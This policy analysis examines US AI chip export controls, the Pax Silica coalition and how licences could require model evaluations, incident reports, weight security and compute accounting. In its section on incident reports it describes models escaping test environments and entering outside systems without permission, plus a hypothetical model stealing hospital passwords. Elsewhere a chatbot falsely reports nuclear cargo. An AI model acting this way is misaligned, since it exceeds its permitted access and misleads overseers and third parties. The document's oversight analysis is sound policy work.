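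The threshold is well below the scale of frontier training. If each H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, 760 of them perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, they would need 38 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would require a training licence, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶, the level at which the Diffusion Rule began to control model weights.

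BIS had a reason to set the threshold low, since it also wanted to limit the running of advanced models, which takes far fewer chips than training them. A low threshold also leaves room for gains in efficiency. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, as in the research Egan cites, then two years from now customers just under the limit will be able to do what would take eight times as much computing power today.

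To prevent operators from staying under the limit by spreading a customer over several buildings, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one. If five linked sites each rent 600 H100s to Chinese companies, their total is 3,000 chips, and the licence requirement applies. If the sites are not linked, each is below the threshold. A customer renting from all five would then have trouble using all 3,000 chips for one training run, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, but it could still use them all to run finished models.

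### The recommender exemption

The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next. BIS judged that these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters commercially because Chinese shopping and video apps have hundreds of millions of users abroad.

Here BIS considered what a customer does with the chips as well as where its parent company is. A Chinese retailer can rent any number of chips in Tarsia to recommend shoes, but can train a large language model on them only if its supplier is licensed. BIS evidently thinks data centre operators can tell these uses apart reliably enough to base a rule on the difference. If they can, a rule could also require evaluations only from customers who train large models.

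Telling the two uses apart may be harder than BIS assumes. The same chips can do both, and a provider that respects its customers' privacy may see little beyond how busy the chips are. A developer could rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and use half of them for something else at night. To know this, the provider would need either technical monitoring, of the kind G42 has offered, or honest reporting from the customer.

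### Ninety days for existing customers

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". That threat will worry operators that plan to expand much more than those that have all the chips they want and expect to run them until they wear out.

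Morrison Foerster says the rule also contains contestable claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. Operators may therefore hesitate to apply, since applying would reveal to BIS exactly what they had been doing. Developers might likewise hesitate to report incidents under a safety condition if they thought BIS would use their reports to punish them.

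### Licences for five countries

The rule's other main part requires licences for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the five countries that BIS considers diversion risks. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

According to Stan, the exemption for American-owned companies depends on monthly reports. BIS may reasonably believe that it can punish an American parent more easily than a foreign one. But if monthly reports are enough to control the risk at an American company, BIS could have offered the same terms to a Malaysian company that agreed to inspections. Instead, the exemption gives Malaysian customers another reason to rent from American companies.

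The rule also affects companies that design their own chips. Factories that make the most advanced chips must presume that a customer's design is an AI chip subject to export controls, unless the customer can show otherwise. BIS has now narrowed the ways that designers in countries facing a licence requirement can do this. A Singaporean company therefore can't easily avoid the new rule by designing its own chip and having it made in Taiwan.

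Governments also have an incentive to cooperate. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. These penalties depend on a government's conduct, and BIS's description of them does not exempt allies. Thailand, a treaty ally of the United States, is already on the list of five. But a government avoids the penalties by stopping smugglers, regardless of its developers' safety practices.

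### Singapore's four days

Singapore signed an American-led declaration on technology security on 15 November 2026. The licence requirement for chips going to Singapore took effect four days later.

American officials had some grounds for concern. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1 percent of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 figures in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use, won’t allow circumvention* (Tham, 2026, The Straits Times). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that most of these chips never enter the country, because sellers record the sale in Singapore and send the goods elsewhere. This practice is common in international trade and doesn't prove that anyone diverted the chips, but it makes them harder to trace.

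Singapore had also cooperated with American inspectors. Its police and customs service began investigating several companies in February 2025, and in June BIS officials visited Megaspeed to check its goods and documents. After the November announcement, Wong offered to arrange more visits. He said that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but would act against companies that used Singapore to evade them.

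Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Department of Justice and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. If the ministry is right, the US agencies were partly responsible for the failure to settle the diversion question.

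Singapore has a better claim than most countries to take AI safety seriously. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed with its government to hold technical exchanges with the country's AI safety and security institutions. Ng also reports that Singapore, Norway and Finland proposed practical steps on matters such as reporting safety incidents. The digital development minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI safety to aviation safety, for which manufacturers, airlines and international bodies share responsibility. A supplier that rewarded safe development would have counted all this in Singapore's favour, but none of it exempted Singaporean companies from the new licences.

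Singapore, a close American partner, lost easy access to chips, which rarely happened to close partners under the nuclear suppliers' rules. It lost that access over diversion, and its safety work did not prevent this. Nationality also mattered, because an American company in the same industrial park kept its access by filing reports.

Singapore may still persuade BIS to lift the requirement. On 17 November, Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. If BIS lifts the requirement, other countries on the list will learn whether they need to go through more inspections or whether an investment pledge or another declaration is enough.

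### Reactions

Singapore's government described the country as a trusted business hub with a strong rule of law and said it did not condone companies that used their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Officials asked for clear rules and continued access, but avoided attacking the rule and did not dispute the right of the United States to set conditions.

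Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warned that the crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data-centre boom. That seems too strong for projects with American owners, which are exempt from the destination licence, although they still need a licence to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. Local operators that built their business on Chinese customers have much more to lose. They may need one licence to receive chips and another to keep serving those customers with the chips they already have.

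### Who will enforce it

BIS has given itself a lot to check. It must assess applications from five more countries, read monthly reports about American-owned sites, judge which data centres count as linked, and trace the ultimate owners of cloud customers around the world. BIS estimated that even the much narrower January rule was likely to add about 100 applications a year.

BIS has few staff where they matter most. In 2023, researchers at the Center for a New American Security found that a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The number may have grown since, but an officer who can visit a few sites a month can't verify what thousands of customers are doing with rented chips. BIS will have to rely mainly on exporters, data centres and host governments.

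Those companies therefore need to understand the rules. Penalties for violations are rising while government training and outreach have slowed, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) similarly finds that the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. Large fines may be enough to keep Nvidia careful, since its lawyers read BIS notices. They will have less effect on a data-centre owner in Johor or São Paulo who has never dealt with BIS and may not know that changing customers can now require an American licence.

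A safety condition would need even more help from industry. Exporters can understand a limit on TPP without special training, but a requirement to evaluate models would raise questions about which tests count and who may run them. BIS would have to answer many such questions before it could fairly fine anyone.

### Comments until January

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies focus on the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. Commenters could also propose that BIS favour applicants whose customers submit their models to outside evaluation, since case-by-case review lets BIS consider this.

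They may find it hard to change anything before the rule starts to have practical effect. The deadline for existing data centres comes only 29 days after comments close, and because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, BIS may need their approval to revise it.

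## Pax Silica and the American AI Exports Program

Pax Silica is a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. Singapore's government signed the coalition's declaration on technology security four days before chips going to the country began to need a licence. The coalition includes both sellers and buyers of chips, and Russia, which blocks decisions at the Wassenaar Arrangement, cannot block them here. Its members could therefore agree on a common safety condition more easily than Wassenaar's could, although their commitments so far are about trade, investment and protection from rivals.

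### Who belongs

Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs the initiative, signed the founding declaration on 12 December 2025 with representatives of Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Most of the early members control something the others need. CEPA's *Pax Silica* cites Japan's chemicals and optics and Australia's minerals as examples.

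The UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026 and India in February. Ten more countries signed in one week in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), in China's Global Times, lists Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan among them. The European Commission signed for the EU. The coalition now has 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

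Taiwan's presence matters because it is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. If Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States all applied the same condition, it would cover nearly every stage of making a leading chip.

CEPA found the criteria for joining Pax Silica unclear. Unlike with Wassenaar, a government that wants to join cannot look up a list of requirements and start meeting them. Bean also notes complaints that the coalition leaves out Canada and Mexico.

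### What members promise and receive

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) reproduces the founding declaration. Members say they will work together on the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and AI models. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies", respond to unfair trade practices and protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control".

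In return, members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This is the closest the declaration comes to offering chips, but the commitment is weak. The declaration does not define a trusted partner, and the European Commission has confirmed that it is not legally binding, according to Tao. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that Pax Silica had no licensing requirements attached.

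The founding declaration does not mention evaluations or incident reports. It calls "trustworthy systems" essential but does not explain how anyone would recognise one.

By contrast, the June 2026 *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports "pro-innovation regulation" and wider access to compute. Thirty-five economies signed it, including some outside the coalition. It uses the word "test" only in a passage about helping companies to test, deploy and scale their systems. MLex summarised the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A signatory could still require evaluations and argue that safe models attract investment, but it would have to justify the requirement to Washington.

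The coalition may also have money to offer. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The State Department said the declaration turned shared principles into "a working partnership with a common baseline", according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

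The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology, which includes goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capability, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, power networks and data systems. A technology counts as sensitive if its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by a hostile party could give that party a military or economic advantage, or endanger national security. Because this definition is about technology reaching the wrong people, it clearly covers the theft of a model's weights, but probably doesn't cover a developer releasing a dangerous model without testing it.

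They also proposed five working groups:

- pro-innovation policy
- adoption of AI in major industries
- supply-chain cooperation
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- security and resilience

The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes. It creates no common control list or binding limits on exports to China, according to the Chinese outlet 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Times of Oman and Bureaucracy Times both describe the declaration's contents in some detail, but neither mentions evaluations or incident reporting.

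Six days earlier, a different group of nine governments, along with nine companies, had made those commitments in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in sharing timely information about serious ones.

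Japan and Britain signed both declarations. Finland and the Netherlands, which also belong to Pax Silica, signed the one in Paris. The United States did not, though Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did.

The Paris signatories face no trade penalty if they ignore their promises. A government that never publishes an evaluation can buy as many chips as before. However, the text says that "clear incentives" can encourage developers to prioritize safety, and easier access to chips could be one of them.

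### Membership and licences

Membership in Pax Silica does not automatically change a country's licence treatment. BIS still put Singapore, a founding member, on its list of countries that need licences. BIS improved the UAE's treatment six months after it joined, but gave mainly military and commercial reasons for the change.

Membership might still help informally, because a government that meets American officials regularly has more chances to argue its case, as Singapore's did two days after the San Francisco signing. But officials could grant or withhold that help without explaining why, so it gives a country little incentive to supervise its developers better.

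One project does tie better treatment to conduct. In August 2026 the State Department invited bids to build a "Silicon Highway", a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. A company shipping servers through the Panama Canal, for example, would use cryptographic records to prove what was in each container, and software would compare those records with customs declarations and shipping data. Cargo that qualified would get faster processing. Bureaucracy Times reports that the department proposed spending up to $50 million, but it could not confirm that anyone had won the contract or that work had begun.

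This is a diversion condition, since the checks concern where goods go. But a shipper qualifies for the faster service by proving what it is doing, regardless of its parent company's nationality, unless the final rules add a nationality test. The coalition could likewise offer faster licences to developers that share evaluation results and report incidents.

### Selling the whole package

The State Department runs Pax Silica, and the Commerce Department runs the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created in July 2025 with Executive Order 14320. The exports program is meant to get other countries to adopt American AI and rely less on technology from American adversaries.

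Suppose the health ministry of Tarsia, the imaginary country from earlier examples, wants an AI system for its hospitals. An American chip company, a cloud provider and a model developer form a consortium and propose a package to the Commerce Department. Under the order, a package has to include:

- chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
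- measures to keep the models and systems secure
- applications for particular uses, such as health care

The consortium also names the countries it wants to sell to, explains who will build, own and run the data centres, and lists the federal help it wants. It must comply with American export controls and limits on investment abroad. Commerce then consults the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office before choosing the winners. Winners get priority for federal loans, loan guarantees, feasibility studies and political risk insurance. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes the result as an inventory of full packages from American-led consortia for foreign buyers to choose from.

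The order sets out duties for sellers but has no separate list for buyers. Tarsia would have to follow the usual export rules, and it would rely on American companies for almost every part of its system. That dependence would work partly like a loyalty condition, because leaving later might mean replacing its chips, cloud service and models together. Tarsia's best alternative would therefore be worth less than before the sale, and the United States would have more leverage.

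Tarsia anticipated this. After the American restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, a careful buyer would ask what happens if Washington cuts off one layer of the package. GPPi links the programme to the European debate about those restrictions.

The programme offers two ways to introduce a safety condition, neither of which depends on Tarsia's alliances. One is for Commerce to require outside evaluation of any model in a package before promoting the package abroad. This requirement would fall on American developers, so foreign buyers could not complain that Washington demanded tests it did not require at home. But it would cover only the models Tarsia buys, not those a Tarsian developer trains on the exported chips.

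Federal lenders could cover the second group. The US Export-Import Bank has long reviewed the environmental effects of large projects before financing them. It could also ask a borrower to report serious AI incidents, and it could pay out the loan in stages so that it could stop paying if the borrower concealed one. In the earlier bargaining model, a cheap loan worth 1 to Tarsia raises the value of access from 10 to 11 and increases the room for conditions from 4 to 5.

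Rich buyers, including those in the Gulf, could do without the loan. Commerce would also have to slow down a programme meant to win markets before Chinese companies do, and the order contains no instruction to trade speed for safety.

### Europe's $40 billion

The EU and the United States came closer to exchanging chips for security standards in a joint statement on trade in August 2025. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States said it would try to make the exports easier once those requirements were in place.

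The arrangement has the right order for a condition, because the buyer acts first and the supplier responds. It also applies to close allies, which the Diffusion Rule's standards mostly did not. But the requirements concern diversion, and neither side promised much. BIS had already stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, so most EU countries could buy advanced chips without a licence, and an EU government that never adopted the requirements would have lost little.

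Progress since then has been slow. The EU plans up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres that would presumably buy many of the chips, but officials do not expect to choose the companies to build them until early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). In mid-2026 an EU delegation visited the United States to plan a technology dialogue on frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. An EU representative quoted in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) said the EU's legislation was "not up for negotiation".

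That legislation includes the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. These rules resemble a safety condition, but the EU does not use them to decide who gets chips, and the US government regards European AI regulation as a burden.

The two sides disagreed again before the San Francisco signing. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions and feared for their freedom to regulate. According to 观察者网, some of them wanted objective criteria for "sensitive technology", because a loose definition might let Washington press them into new restrictions. The two sides also disagreed over the term "Super Intelligence" (SI), which American government texts now use in place of "AI". Because European law regulates "AI",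 a different term could cause legal confusion. The final text has a footnote explaining that, for some participants, the two terms mean the same thing.

On 11 November, EU governments gave the Commission a mandate to negotiate, too late for it to sign on 15 November. American officials expected the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within the week.

If a single noun needed a footnote, negotiators would probably need far longer to agree on what counts as an adequate evaluation. But the European demand for objective criteria would help a safety condition, since a developer can't be expected to meet an unwritten standard.

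### China's criticism

A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration the next day, saying that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed groups or divide the field by ideology. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the coalition an "exclusive small circle" and argued that shutting China out would raise costs, slow innovation and cause American companies to lose markets. Ding Chun, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Tao that Europe might have to obey American rules outside American territory and buy more American products.

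China has an interest in weakening the coalition and also uses supply chains as leverage. It produces about 98 percent of the world's gallium, a metal used in high-performance chips, and has required licences for gallium exports since 2023. But some European governments share part of its complaint. France called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report that Tao cites.

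In summer 2026 China set up its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its appeal will depend partly on whom it invites, and EconoTimes reports that the EU had received no formal invitation by 23 October. WAICO also can't offer large numbers of advanced chips, though China can offer open models and a say in decisions.

Helberg replies that members are escaping dependence, not creating it. When India joined, he said "no to weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). Member governments have mostly stressed what they hope to gain. For example, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) promised stronger supply chains and new opportunities for European business.

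This reply addresses dependence on China but not exclusion. The coalition could answer the exclusion complaint better by publishing a safety standard that any country could meet and rewarding those that did, whether or not they were members. China would then have to object to the standard itself. But many members joined to rely less on China and would hardly welcome a rule that could qualify Chinese developers for more American chips.

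### What a working group would need

The working group on security and resilience is the obvious place to write a safety condition, but its remit is uncertain. Times of Oman calls its subject "SI security and resilience", and Bureaucracy Times "technology security and resilience". The first name could cover whether a model is dangerous, while the second suggests protecting chips and factories from thieves and spies. Members would need to say explicitly that the group may consider how developers test their models. They could build on the Paris signatories' existing commitment to common evaluation methods.

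The group would then need something to offer or withhold. BIS issues the licences, so a standard would change nothing until BIS agreed to recognise it. BIS could start by extending the November 2026 rule's exemption for American-owned companies to companies from any coalition country, if they have their models evaluated and report incidents. Singapore would be a good test case because of its work on incident reporting.

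This would help careful companies in Singapore but would not affect a careless one in Manchester, which can already import chips without a licence. To put that company's access at risk, BIS would have to create a licence requirement for close allies, whom even the Diffusion Rule exempted.

Much of the resistance would come from Washington. At India's signing in February 2026, Helberg presented the partnership as a way to counter efforts that might constrain technological progress, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026). An official who holds that view is unlikely to propose mandatory evaluations. Nvidia opposed the Diffusion Rule and would probably oppose any condition that reduced its sales. The working group on pro-innovation policy could also become a place to complain about the security group's proposals.

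Buyers might be easier to persuade if they helped write the rules. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, told Axios that trusted partners should be included so that everyone applies similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The EU would probably want compliance with the AI Act to count, which would spare its developers a second set of tests. Japan, Britain, Finland and the Netherlands made the Paris commitments, so they would be the most likely sponsors. Japan and the Netherlands also control equipment and materials that chipmakers need, which gives Washington a reason to listen to them.

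A Senate committee has called for a strategy covering Pax Silica and international cooperation on economic security, according to Bureaucracy Times. The request is not law, but senators could ask the State Department to explain in that strategy whether Pax Silica members should evaluate their models and share incident reports.

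## Writing and checking a safety condition

A government that wanted to attach a safety condition to chips could copy most of the wording from existing laws and company promises. It would be harder to decide who owes each duty and to check whether they had met it.

Suppose Tarsia is now an American partner, and a Tarsian company applies for a licence to buy 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It will put them in one data centre and rent them out. Two AI developers will take 5,000 chips each. A weather service, several hospitals and a changing group of small companies will share the other 10,000.

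### The buyer is not the developer

The company that buys the chips will guard and cool them, but it won't train anything. A licence condition requiring it to test its models would achieve nothing, because it has none. The two developers have models but are not parties to the sale, and one may be a third-country start-up that BIS has never dealt with.

The licence can apply to a cloud operator's customers through the rental contract. It could let the operator rent out large amounts of compute only to customers who accept the safety duties in writing, and require the operator to suspend those who break them. If a customer sublets its chips, the same terms would have to bind the new user.

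The operator would be reluctant to enforce the condition because doing so could lose it revenue. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, a customer with 5,000 of them pays about $7.2 million a month. Test results and incident reports should therefore go straight to Tarsia's regulator and BIS, and the regulator should be able to order a suspension itself. This also protects the developers, who may not want the operator to read their test results. The operator only needs to know whether each customer's certificate is valid.

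### Who crosses the threshold

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If developers achieve 40 percent of that in practice, the whole site performs

20,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

The time needed to reach the two most common legal thresholds follows from that.

| Threshold | Whole site | One developer with 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations (EU) | 15 days | 59 days |
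| 10²⁶ operations (California, New York) | 146 days | 585 days |

At 10²⁶ operations, the condition would probably apply to nobody, since few developers would spend 19 months on one training run. It would apply to either of the large tenants after two months of training if the threshold were 10²⁵. Gomes notes that the EU's AI Act presumes that models above this lower threshold have high-impact capabilities. California and New York also use a revenue test, limiting their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Tarsia's licence should omit the revenue test, because a start-up with rich investors and no sales can train the same model.

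The operator can work out in advance which customers might cross the threshold. A customer needs about 3,250 chips to reach 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so any contract of that size could trigger the duties before training begins. A cautious regulator would choose a smaller number, because a skilled developer may get more than the assumed 40 percent of peak speed from its chips, and training with 8-bit numbers can nearly double their speed. The developer would also have to declare any part of the run that it did elsewhere, because the operator's records can't show it.

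A threshold would still miss a small tenant who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model. Gomes points out that European guidelines have the same gap, because they place a developer's duties only on those who modify a model significantly. The operator could forbid tenants from removing safeguards in its contracts, but it would rarely notice a breach.

### Evaluations

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed text to borrow. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. If a model may pose systemic risks, the developer evaluates it and sends the European AI Office a report before release. The developer also brings in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed or no qualified evaluators can be found. Tarsia may not have any qualified evaluators, so the second exception could let its developers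 skip independent evaluation altogether. The licence could avoid this by accepting evaluators from any country on an agreed list.

Illinois will instead require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, under a law signed in July 2026. Auditors can check whether a company kept its own safety promises more easily than they can judge whether a model is dangerous, but a company with weak promises may pass. Yearly audits would also leave long gaps at the Tarsian site, where a developer that needs 59 days to train a model using 10²⁵ operations could train six such models between audits.

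Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with much the same access as its staff, could notice problems sooner. They might hear about an undeclared training run or a worrying test left out of the report. According to Amodei, Anthropic committed to this arrangement without waiting for its competitors and has begun working with such evaluators. He now wants legislation to require them. A Tarsian developer with 60 employees may find this expensive, and may suspect that an American evaluator will pass its secrets to American competitors. Nuclear suppliers eased the same worry about secrecy by leaving inspections to the IAEA. Here, the evaluators could answer to Tarsia's regulator or to an accredited company.

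Private inspectors also have problems. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) proposes making third-party oversight a standard part of American AI exports. The consultancy discloses an interest in the idea, and it leaves open who would accredit the overseers, how they would avoid conflicts of interest and who would be liable for their mistakes. These questions are harder to answer for model testing than for counting chips, because few organisations can test a frontier model and some of them depend on developers for access or income.

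A duty built from these texts might read:

> Before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or using it widely in its own work, the developer gives an accredited outside evaluator enough access and time to test it for the listed dangers. The evaluator sends the results to the regulator. Once a year, an auditor checks that the developer declared every such model.

The United States doesn't impose this on its own developers. An executive order of June 2026 created a review of frontier models before release but made it voluntary, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. In September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*,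 describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board on AI safety.

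The accord gives American negotiators a partial answer to the charge of hypocrisy, since they would be asking Tarsian developers to do what the largest American ones have said they will do. Tarsia could reply that an American company that dismisses its outside auditor would still keep its chips. Nvidia, which also signed, sells chips to most of the other signatories' competitors and could put the four layers into its terms of sale without waiting for BIS, but the sales conditions it announced two months later were about smuggling.

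### Incident reports

Three of the accord's signatories had recently disclosed accidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models also reached beyond their test environments. All of these incidents happened during testing, so a duty that covered only released models would not have applied to them.

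Definitions borrowed from existing law might miss it too. California's list of critical safety incidents includes stolen weights and loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The list might not cover a model that broke into a stranger's server without hurting anyone. The Tarsian licence could instead require the developer to report a list of events, such as a model gaining access to an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone was harmed.

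California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Suppose a Tarsian model escapes from its test environment on 1 March and takes passwords from a hospital. If the developer notices at once, it must tell the regulator by 4 March under New York's deadline and by 16 March under California's 15-day deadline. The hospital could change its passwords in those 12 days. But a developer often doesn't know after three days what happened, and its first account may be wrong. The EU's code deals with this partly by setting deadlines according to the harm, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to health or property.

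Combining the deadlines would give the regulator an early warning and leave time for an investigation:

> Within 72 hours of discovering a listed event, the developer tells the regulator what it knows and which outside organisations may be at risk. It sends a full account within 15 days. The operator reports any listed event that it discovers.

The operator has its own duty because it may see odd network traffic before its customer does.

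To keep developers from hiding accidents, the Tarsian licence could include protections like those in a reporting system that NASA runs for American aviation. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine. The licence could likewise set penalties for concealment and for failing to fix a known fault, but not for reporting an accident.

### The hotline with China

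In late September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses "SI". The presidents' summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

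A reported incident showed why a channel was needed. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), CNN had reported a week earlier that an American military analyst used a chatbot to examine the voyage of a Chinese cargo ship that spring. The chatbot reported that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst realised that the report was baseless. Huxiu infers from the dates that this episode is linked to the hotline, but neither government has confirmed it.

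By mid-November the United States and China were still developing the alert channel and planned to exchange methods for testing models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. Huxiu says they had not agreed on who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, or whether one side may set the threshold alone.

China apparently agreed to share information about incidents without getting any compute in return, probably because each side wants to hear about the other's accidents. Huxiu reports that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip export controls were not on the agenda. This is a single commentary's account, but the AI passages in the two governments' statements don't mention chips either. The United States could offer Tarsia the same exchange. American incident reports would have some value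 to Tarsia's regulator, and the United States could then ask for more of the burdensome duties in return for compute.

### Security for model weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five levels of security according to which attackers each should stop. The first should stop amateurs, and the second should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. The third should stop organised criminals and dishonest employees. The fourth should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and the fifth should stop those states' highest-priority operations. RAND thought reaching the fifth level would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

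The third level is probably a reasonable requirement for a model trained with just over 10²⁵ operations. A foreign intelligence service would have less reason to steal such a model than a frontier one, but a criminal group or an unhappy employee might still try. If a tenant trained a much more capable model, the licence could require the fourth level.

Two companies, the operator and the developer, would have to share the work. The operator controls the doors, the machines and the staff who can touch them, and the AI Diffusion Rule's standards already contain good text for that part. The developer controls the passwords and the number of copies of the weights. A thief with a developer's password doesn't have to get past the guards, so certifying the building alone would give little assurance.

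> The operator and the developer together protect the model weights to at least RAND's third security level. Once a year, an independent team tries to steal a harmless file the same size as the weights and reports how far it got.

An attempted theft is a better test than a checklist, and outsiders can judge the result without knowing anything about the model.

### What the operator's records can show

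A supplier could begin with compute accounting, a method described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The data centre records what its chips do, and an inspector checks that the chip time not explained by the records is too little for a forbidden training run.

The Tarsian site has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million. If the operator can't explain 5 percent of its chips' time, that leaves

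14,400,000 × 0.05 = 720,000 chip-hours a month

which adds up to a full run in less than ten months. Five percent sounds like a small error, but it is the same as 1,000 chips working constantly for an unknown customer. The regulator would therefore want the unexplained share below about 1 percent, at which a secret run would take four years.

Billing records don't show what the chips were computing. Inspectors could look at power use, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to catch a determined cheat this way. They see more promise in limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. For example, a hospital that only runs already trained models could have its chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. The slow connections would be fast enough to send text answers but too slow for the chips to join a large training run. This would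 need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors could then pay less attention to the hospital.

### Inspections and location checks

Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras as soon as Tarsia let them in, as Scher and Thiergart note. They wouldn't need to examine every chip. If 1,000 of the 20,000 had gone missing, a random check of 100 serial numbers would find at least one gap with a probability of

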